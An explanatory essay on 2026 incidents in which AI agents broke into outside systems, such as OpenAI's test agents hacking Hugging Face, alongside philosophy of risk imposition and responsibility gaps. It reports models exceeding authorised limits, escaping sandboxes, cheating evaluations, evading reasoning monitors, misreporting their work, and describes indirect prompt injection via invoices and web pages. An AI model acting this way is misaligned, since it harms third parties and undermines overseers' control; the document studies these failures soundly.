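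On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic made an internal software store unavailable, and the next day responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restricted what agents could do there. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC that night, agents were on the internet again.

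Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI largely accepts this. It says that some of the signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood how important the message board was.

OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it has since deployed, which checks the models' reasoning text, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Another alert would have helped only if somebody had been ready to stop the test, and staff who received an alert on 27 June let the run continue.

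### How far outsiders could check the account

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers early on to treat OpenAI's account sceptically, because it was preliminary and self-reported, and because a story about a model too powerful to contain can serve as advertising. That advice was reasonable at the time, but evidence from Hugging Face, the victim, later confirmed the intrusion, and Wijk and colleagues confirmed the agents' part in it from the original transcripts.

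OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower range of 7 to 13 July, which covers almost all the transcripts they read. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

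They needed that access because nobody could read the material in six days. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The team gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught these assistants making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. They found no deliberate deception but say they might have missed it. Their broad picture is well supported because it draws on both the message board and the transcripts, but exact counts and individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

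The deeper causes have not been established. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address its causes. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Other break-ins and unsanctioned actions

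The events at Hugging Face led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and it found three unrelated cases, Fortune reported in August. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three models entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth in September, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026).

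On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Accounts differ on whether the access exposed any personal health data. The delay matters because people whose medical details may have leaked cannot take precautions until somebody tells them.

The table compares the cases in which agents entered systems belonging to third parties.

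| Whose system | Reported harm | Had the owner agreed? | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents took private code and credentials and accessed five customer datasets; the company rebuilt machines | No | Detected by the victim within about 2 days; told by OpenAI after 9 days |
| A customer of Modal | Agents ran commands in the customer's rented environment | No | About 4 days, when Hugging Face contacted Modal |
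| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Intrusions; a malicious package ran on 15 systems | No | At least 3 months from the earliest case to public disclosure |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access; accounts differ on personal health data | No | 84 days |

The two shortest delays depended on Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and then alerted Modal. OpenAI also notified Hugging Face sooner because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident and could compare evidence.

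The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, has seen related behaviour in testing, recording 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* summarises a separate finding from July that all five of the advanced models the institute examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. They did so in 8 to 14% of cases, which the institute regards as a lower bound. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs included an attack on a system other than the intended target.

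### How common and how serious such break-ins are

These cases show that AI agents from more than one developer have entered real organisations' systems without permission, but not how often this happens. Calculating the rate would require data on how many agents ran in comparable conditions and how many of them broke in unnoticed. Developers hold most of that information.

The number of known incidents also depends on which developers search their records. Anthropic found its three cases only after another company's accident prompted a search. If more developers search, the number will rise even if agents behave no worse than before. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes the results may look more dangerous than one that does neither.

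The institute's figures are more useful here because they include the total number of runs. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. But that category is much broader than break-ins at outside organisations, and agents in cybersecurity tests are told to attack something. An agent that pays invoices has less reason to look for weaknesses in other people's computers. The 700 attacking agents ran on two models and shared discoveries through one message board, so their attacks are closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones.

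The conditions at OpenAI were also unusual, because the company had switched off safeguards and the main model was not available to customers. The case is therefore weak evidence about the risk from ordinary commercial agents, but better evidence about the risk from developers' internal tests, which outsiders have no opportunity to refuse.

The clearest harms so far are exposed private material, misused accounts and a great deal of repair work. Hugging Face reported no damage to its public models, but the agents held credentials and administrator-level powers that could have let them do far more harm, including to the many people who download software and models from the site. The harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for something else, and partly by chance. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running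 at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

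## When is it permissible to expose others to an insecure system?

No autonomous AI system is perfectly secure, so anyone who runs one exposes other people to residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. Banning every such risk would rule out self-driving cars, the care home's agent and even a human clerk doing the same work. The practical question is which of these risks developers and deployers may impose, and on whom.

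In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) distinguishes several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and the expectation value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 5% chance of losing $2 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million have the same expectation value, $100,000. But a person might reasonably accept one and refuse the other, because the second loss is much larger and much less likely.

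In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) observes that mainstream moral theories deal with actions whose outcomes are knowable in advance. A care home that connects an AI agent to its bank account will probably hurt nobody, but it might hurt several people badly. Philosophers have extended their theories to cover actions with uncertain outcomes in three main ways.

### Weighing benefits against expected harm

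Consequentialists judge an action by its results. When the results are uncertain, they usually multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products and choose the action with the highest total.

Suppose the care home's agent has a 5% chance each year of being hijacked, which would cost the people affected a total of $2 million. For $50,000 a year, the home could hire a service that checks unusual payments and messages before they go out, cutting the chance to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $100,000 a year to $20,000. This $80,000 reduction is more than the service costs, so the home should buy it.

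Now suppose the home would bear only a tenth of the loss, and the rest would fall on the residents, the unpaid supplier and the other homes that received the invoice.

| Yearly amounts | Everyone affected | The care home alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Saving | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $50,000 | $50,000 |
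| Net result | $30,000 gain | $42,000 loss |

A manager who looks only at the home's accounts will not buy the safeguard, even if she is careful and knows the odds. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the home bore more than 62.5% of the loss. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. The people who bear that cost could in theory buy the safeguard for the home, since it would save them $72,000 a year, but they would first have to find out about the agent, find one another and agree on how to split the bill.

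Legal liability can make the home bear more of the loss and so give it a reason to buy the safeguard. But expected-cost reasoning ignores who bears the risk, even when the decision-maker counts everyone's losses. If the safeguard cost $90,000, this reasoning implies that the home should do without it, even if the owners kept the $90,000 and the residents bore most of the harm. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* makes this objection to utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism.

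The method also needs a single scale for all harms. *Risk Ethics* describes two candidates, money and quality-adjusted life years. The latter count years of life, giving less weight to years spent in poor health. Critics object that both scales depend on controversial value judgements. The $2 million in the example includes the values someone had to assign to a resident's two days without heart tablets and to the exposure of other residents' illnesses.

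The probabilities are also doubtful. An insurer can estimate the chance of a kitchen fire from long records, but records are a less reliable guide to attacks, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods when a defence works. If the chance of a hijacking without the safeguard were 3%, the safeguard would save only $40,000 and would no longer be worth buying, even counting the savings to everyone. Nobody could prove that 3% was wrong, and the home would have a financial reason to believe it.

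### A right not to be exposed to risk

Hansson examined methods of valuing uncertain combinations of outcomes and concluded that they do not solve the problem. He instead starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. On this view, the resident can object that the home put her at risk for its own convenience, regardless of the total harms and benefits.

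Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. The driver who delivers the tablets might hit a pedestrian. If each pedestrian had an absolute right against that risk, nobody could deliver anything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights, asked in the 1970s how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk stops violating anyone's rights.

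Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid paralysis. The first sets a threshold, so that only risks above it violate a right. The second accepts that people may sometimes infringe the right, provided they compensate those affected. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems to make the right untenable unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

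A threshold is especially hard to set for AI agents because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a hostile email has a 1% chance of hijacking the care home's agent, and the threshold is 2%. The risk from each email is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A model ten times as resistant would reach the same figure after 1,000 attempts. Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts, though more slowly than in this calculation.

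Whether the home violates anyone's right therefore seems to depend on whether its action counts as letting the agent open one email or as running the agent for a year. The year is the better unit, because the home decides once to install the agent and cannot control how many hostile emails arrive. So a threshold for AI agents should cover a period of use and assume a determined attacker.

Compensation works well for some of the harms in the example and badly for others. The home can repay the supplier with interest, but it cannot make a resident's medical history private again once strangers have read it. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that when harms call for repair rather than payment, it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than anyone could realistically repair. By analogy, even without knowing the probability of an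 attack, the home could cap the agent's payments at a sum it could refund and keep the medical letters where the agent cannot open them.

Hansson's solution is that the right not to be put at risk can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers put one another at risk, but each can travel because the others accept the same terms. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, also looks for principles that balance the rights of the person exposed against those of the person who acts, and says that earlier attempts were only sketches.

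Hansson's condition distinguishes between people whom a simple total would group together. The resident may gain if the agent orders her tablets more reliably than a busy clerk did, but the pharmacy's other customers gain nothing from an agent that might break in and push their orders down the queue. The condition gives less guidance on how large the advantage must be or who decides whether the system is fair.

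### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists, who mostly follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows the action. They compare people's complaints one at a time, without adding them together. A slight convenience for each of a thousand staff therefore cannot outweigh a serious injury to one resident, whereas it could for consequentialists, who add up benefits and harms.

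When an arrangement imposes risk, contractualists have to decide whether to assess complaints before the event (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). Suppose 100,000 people live in homes that use such agents, and each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying because a hijacking interrupts her medicine. In return, each gets her prescriptions on time more often. *Ex ante*, every resident might accept this, since her own risk is tiny and she benefits. But on average one resident will die each year, and her complaint *ex post* is that she lost her life so that others could have a somewhat better service. That seems a good reason to reject the arrangement.

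The *ex ante* view can therefore permit a policy that its supporters expect to kill somebody, as long as nobody knows who will die. The *ex post* view seems too strict, because similar reasoning would also forbid air travel and road deliveries. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues that the *ex post* view is still defensible despite recent criticism, and considers how its defenders could avoid prohibiting such valuable activities.

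The philosopher Endörfer suggests compensation as a possible compromise. Banning highly beneficial activities would be a great loss and seems intuitively wrong, so society could allow them and require payment for the harm they cause. This greatly weakens the supplier's complaint. Compensation does little for the resident who dies, although her family would at least not bear the financial loss.

A care-home manager has to decide before philosophers settle this question. She faces what Van de Poel (2025) describes as moral uncertainty, in which decision-makers may be unsure whether to seek the greatest good or to protect individual rights, as well as unsure of the facts. She can at least look for choices that several moral theories support. All three approaches support a cheap safeguard that prevents a serious harm to outsiders. Their conclusions differ when the safeguard is expensive, or when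 the people exposed get nothing in return.

### Releasing agents with a known weakness to prompt injection

Developers sell AI agents that they know outsiders can hijack. The first argument for doing so is that people lose benefits while they wait. An agent that orders medicines and pays bills leaves staff more time for residents, and developers who waited for a complete cure for prompt injection might wait forever. Human clerks also make mistakes and fall for fraud, so the fair comparison is with a clerk, not a perfect system.

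Developers also learn from use. In its assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal that its models had problems this severe. Laboratory tests evidently miss problems that appear in real use. This supports a gradual release in which users know they are taking part in a trial and agents can do little damage, but it doesn't support giving an agent full access to a care home's bank account on the first day.

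A careful developer can also argue that if it holds back, customers will buy a worse product from a rival. This is plausible because Gray Swan's tests found a wide gap between models. If the home would otherwise use an agent that attackers can hijack much more easily, the residents are better off with the careful developer's product. But the argument works only if the product is safer and customers are ready to switch. Any developer can claim that both are true, and if they all do, none of them will delay release.

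Those who want developers to hold back can point to the lack of consent. Suppose the company that sold the agent had warned the manager about prompt injection. She could then accept the risk to the home's money, but she could not accept risks on behalf of the supplier or the families who write to the home. The warning would still have given her a reason to restrict what the agent could do, and would have made it harder for her to defend leaving it unrestricted.

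Applying least privilege, by limiting the agent to a list of approved suppliers and a separate mailbox, would have removed most of the danger with little extra work. A consequentialist would tell the home to adopt both restrictions, and the resident could reasonably reject an arrangement without them, so the home was not entitled to run the agent with unrestricted access.

With both restrictions in place, the answer is probably different. A hijacking could still delay an order, but the possible harm is smaller and the residents get something in return. This passes the expected-cost test on most plausible figures and meets Hansson's condition for the residents, though a strict *ex post* contractualist might still object. Choosing a model that attackers can usually hijack would also need a very good reason if a much more resistant one were available at a similar price.

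### Testing dangerous capabilities near other people's systems

Nobody can find out how well a model attacks computers without letting it try. If the developer leaves the safeguards on, the test also measures the safeguards and may underestimate what a criminal could do after getting around them. OpenAI switched the safeguards off for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was also deliberately running its models without safeguards when they entered other organisations' systems.

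Testing models for dangerous capabilities can protect the public. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a system. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed the company's model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By the company's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI needed tests to learn this, and a developer that avoided such tests would release its models without knowing how dangerous they were.

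But this argument supports testing, and testing need not expose outsiders. Testers get much the same measurement when an agent attacks a practice target on an isolated machine as when the isolation is faulty. Nothing OpenAI learned about its test questions from Hugging Face's exposure justified putting Hugging Face at risk. Releasing an agent is different, because an agent that never reads messages from outsiders is of little use to a care home.

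Some tests require contact with the outside world. Anthropic describes one in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Mythos 5 access to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. The exposure had a purpose, because testers cannot observe how a model behaves on the internet without giving it access. It still needed a separate justification, because the people whose systems the model might reach had not agreed to take part. The testers therefore owed them close supervision and a quick way to stop the run.

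Good isolation is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards have involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Before July, the company had in effect avoided some of these costs by putting other people at risk, much like the care home that does without the $50,000 safeguard.

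Even expensive isolation can fail. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its strengthened research environments, the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the live internet. A developer's models may therefore improve at escaping faster than its staff improve at containing them. This is the strongest reason for pausing work, since extra care during a test does little good if the isolation fails.

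### The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. On 31 August, Anthropic described its response to its three break-ins. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. For several weeks it paused the riskier environments for reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

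Anthropic had resumed its in-house tests and most of its RL training by the time of the announcement. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring tools. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that Anthropic gave no date for restarting the external evaluations. It is unclear whether they have fully restarted since.

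OpenAI's first pause came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, when it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted the runs one by one. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said it had slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. It wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

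OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs, then restarted it on 28 August. The company says it did not halt all research during the pause.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either this alert had a lower priority or the response was too slow.

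OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had blocked internet access and fixed the flaws its own agents had found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the pause also helped people with no connection to OpenAI.

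Both of OpenAI's training pauses have therefore ended, but it is less clear whether they lasted long enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

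Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the August pause a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and not that they delay for a fixed period. Axios adds that nothing guarantees that developers will do this, and names market pressure as one of the deciding factors.

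OpenAI has promised to slow or stop its work whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable" risk. But the company decides what is unacceptable, and its position resembles the care home's. A developer that pauses bears much of the cost in idle staff, late products and lost sales, while a break-in mainly hurts others. It will therefore tend to resume too early, even if its staff judge the danger honestly. Bad publicity and the threat of regulation weaken this tendency because they make a break-in more harmful to the developer. They probably help to explain why both companies paused after public incidents, while OpenAI let its tests continue after the private warnings of May and June.

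The same bias affects any company that wants to wait while its rivals continue. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify, partly because it is difficult to keep safety ahead of capability. If all the leading developers stopped together, none would lose customers to the others, and the argument about rivals would be much weaker.

### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

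On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. A different model had escaped its restrictions eight days earlier.

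Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose in this case between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. The agent's persistence gets the care home's medicines delivered by Friday, but it might also lead the agent to use the pharmacy's password.

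OpenAI accepted a commercial loss by holding the model back to protect people who might never have heard of it. A developer guided only by its own expected costs would rarely do this. But the delay was short, and on 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing shows how much pressure the company was under, though it does not prove that competition was the deciding factor.

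The evidence on whether the successor is safer is mixed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's independent tests, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. According to OpenAI's own documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1.

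The documentation also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. A model that behaves differently under test could rarely cheat in tests and still act outside its limits in a care home. The tests may therefore understate the residual risk that OpenAI has asked other people to bear.

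## Who is morally responsible when a system is hijacked or exceeds its limits?

The care home had no right to give its agent unrestricted access, but that does not settle who is to blame for the missed heart tablets. A manager who had never heard of prompt injection, and had no reason to, might have acted wrongly but still have a good excuse.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. Neither excuse works for someone who is at fault for lacking control or knowledge. The driver has no excuse if he skipped the car's last three inspections, and the nurse has none if she ignored a notice about the labels.

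### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can do harm for which nobody meets both conditions for responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the manual specifies what the machine will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

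Matthias then considers a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. The lift changes its own rules while it is in use, in response to what happens in the building.
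3. The manufacturer therefore could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay, and neither could the operator.
4. It would be unjust to blame either of them.
5. Nobody else had more control than they did, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues that better engineering would not remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He also thinks people will not give up such machines, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.

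The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that this one will. But people can deserve blame for knowingly taking a risk even if they cannot predict the outcome, as when a drunk driver does not know whether he will hit anyone. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers. A responsibility gap is therefore most plausible when nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm.

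Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, even though it has correct information about the surrender and makes no targeting error. He holds that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the people killed in it, so he asks who is answerable for these deaths.

The programmers of an autonomous weapon would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned buyers that it might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its programmers control what it does, and blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer took a risk by launching the weapon, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame him for targets the weapon chose itself. The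 weapon cannot be held responsible either, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commanders' control but are too young to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who took the blame.

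Sparrow's argument depends on what it means for a weapon to "really choose" its targets. He accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because everyone knows shells sometimes do. If autonomy were only unpredictability, the same reasoning would make the commander responsible for an autonomous weapon. Sparrow says autonomy must be something more, but admits that its nature "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also says the autonomous weapons of his time were still comparable to artillery. AI agents take steps that nobody planned, but this alone does not show that they have the stronger kind of autonomy he describes.

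### Responsibility for setting up the conditions

Many critics of the gap argument look at what people did before the machine acted. Somebody decided to connect the agent to the bank account, even though the manager did not choose to pay the thief. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) compares the user of an agent to an employer who delegates work. The employer remains responsible for the delegate's foreseeable actions, so a user can never pass all responsibility to the companies that made the model or the tool.

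The rule applies only if the model has no backdoor and the tool contains no hidden malicious instructions. A home that bought a poisoned model in good faith would fall outside it. The rule also covers only foreseeable actions, so it narrows the gap without closing it.

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever autonomous robots do. If the care home's owner made such a promise, the resident's family would know whom to ask for an explanation and an apology. But a promise cannot make someone deserve blame, just as a mother who offers to take the punishment for her son's burglary does not become guilty of it. The proposal is therefore more useful for accountability than for moral responsibility.

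### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has treated several problems as one. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with one of these, which the paper calls the culpability gap, in which harm occurs and nobody deserves blame for it.

A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot give the patient reasons for it. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. If a local council ran the care home, the families might find that only a private contractor's engineers understood the agent. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or run a system do not know of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil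 it.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows why it is useful to distinguish blame from explanation. The warnings OpenAI missed make a reasonable case for blaming people at the company. But nobody has yet established why the models behaved as they did, so the victims still lack a full explanation.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the culpability gap existed before learning machines. Large organisations already had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each has a reasonable excuse. A crash involving a partly automated car may depend on the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, the agency that set the standards and other drivers whose journeys supplied the training data. AI adds to the problem by making each contribution harder to predict and explain.

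A culpability gap can cause further harm, because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject both the view that the gap cannot be closed and the view that it is an illusion. They recommend designing whole organisations, as well as software, for "meaningful human control", so that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in charge of it.

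### Accepting a gap in return for less harm

Even a real responsibility gap might be worth accepting if the system prevented enough harm. Suppose human clerks in a thousand care homes miss 50 medicine orders a year, and someone is to blame for each one. AI agents would miss only ten, but four of those would be nobody's fault. A regulator who insisted on clerks so that someone could always be blamed would be accepting 40 more missed orders a year. That would be a strange choice, since blame matters largely because harm does.

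If a human clerk and an AI agent caused equal harm, the clerk would be preferable because a person could answer for it. But victims can often receive repair without anyone being blamed. A care home could owe a resident help because its agent caused her trouble, or because it saved money by using the agent, even if nobody there was at fault. The lack of anyone who can answer for the harm matters more when the family reasonably wants someone to admit wrongdoing.

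The argument needs qualifying for insecure systems. The figure of ten missed orders might hold only until thieves learn to exploit the agents, and perhaps only while developers have a reason, such as fear of blame, to keep improving security. On this argument, a responsibility gap is acceptable if agents reduce harm overall, but nobody has shown that they do in work like the care home's.

### When an attacker intervenes

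Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines that do harm by themselves, whereas a hijacking has a guilty human behind it. The thief knew what his invoice would do and freely chose to send it. He may never have thought about heart tablets, but anyone who empties a care home's account can foresee that its residents may suffer. He therefore deserves blame for that harm as well as for the theft.

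If he is never caught, the family lacks accountability, but there is no culpability gap, because he still deserves the blame even though nobody knows who he is.

Companies that build agents might say that the hijacker's guilt excuses them. Lawyers and philosophers discuss such claims in terms of intervening acts, which are things another person freely does between someone's earlier conduct and the harm. An intervening act often relieves the earlier person of blame. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife to an apparently ordinary customer is not to blame if he stabs his neighbour with it.

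Another person's freely chosen wrongdoing does not relieve someone of responsibility if their duty was to guard against that very act. If a landlord leaves the lock on the front door broken for a month and a burglar robs the tenants, the landlord is not excused because the burglar acted freely, since the lock was there to stop people who choose to break in.

Hiding instructions in an invoice is the kind of attack that a developer of email agents should guard against. NIST's catalogue had described this technique, called indirect prompt injection, by March 2025, and developers test for it. The developer need not have foreseen this particular invoice, just as the landlord need not have known which burglar would come or when.

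A developer who carelessly exposes people to theft is still to blame when a thief takes advantage. The developer's wrong is usually less serious than the thief's, but the thief's guilt does not reduce it. If it did, a company would deserve less blame for the same poor security when the criminals who exploited it were more vicious.

When developers are blamed because an attack succeeded, they can fairly reply that nobody knows how to prevent every injection, and that a landlord has no duty to fit a bank vault door. That reply is less convincing when they are blamed because one successful attack could empty the whole account, since limiting the agent to approved suppliers was easy and effective.

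All this assumes that investigators can tell whether there was an attacker. Happe and colleagues warn that a language model may generate a false justification for an action afterwards, which makes it hard to establish why an agent acted. They describe how a hostile web page could instruct an agent that was scanning it to attack a different site. The owner of the attacked site would see an attack from the agent, with no sign of who wrote the instructions. A deployer whose agent had broken in without outside instruction would therefore have a reason to blame an unknown hacker. Happe and colleagues recommend that developers build in logging so that investigators can trace what happened.

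### When there is no attacker

The case for a responsibility gap is strongest in the pharmacy story, where the agent broke in without a thief directing it. If the developer and the home both have good excuses, nobody is to blame.

Happe and colleagues help to explain why such excuses may be plausible. They study agents for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its computers and find the weaknesses. Compared with older hacking tools, these agents are indeterminate in three ways:

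- **Behaviour:** the same agent may act differently on two runs, and its users cannot reliably find out why.
- **Impact:** the agent has no fixed list of targets. A researcher who writes an attack on one program can warn its maker and wait for a repair, but the developer of a general-purpose agent has no particular company to warn.
- **Users:** people can run the agent without the long training that taught earlier professionals both technique and ethics.

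Older tools usually had only one of these properties, and their other limits compensated for it. Metasploit, a well-known collection of ready-made attacks, made hacking accessible to more people, but its set of attacks was fixed and its operator chose the target. According to Happe and colleagues, AI agents are the first hacking tools to lack all three limits.

An agent's unpredictable behaviour and open-ended impact make a particular harm harder to foresee, which supports the developer's excuse that they could not have foreseen it. That excuse is weaker when the agent has many untrained users, because a company that sells an agent to thousands of small businesses can be nearly certain that some of them will give it too much access.

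The excuse also weakens with time. The first developer whose agent broke into a stranger's computer might reasonably have said that nobody expected it, but no developer of a similar agent can say so after the incidents of 2026.

OpenAI could not fully rely on this excuse even in July. Nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but after the incidents of May and June the company knew of the general danger and could have stopped the tests.

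Dividing blame inside the company is harder. The people who trained the research model, those who switched off its safeguards and those who handled the alerts may each have known only part of what was relevant, so this looks more like the problem of many hands than a case in which nobody could have known.

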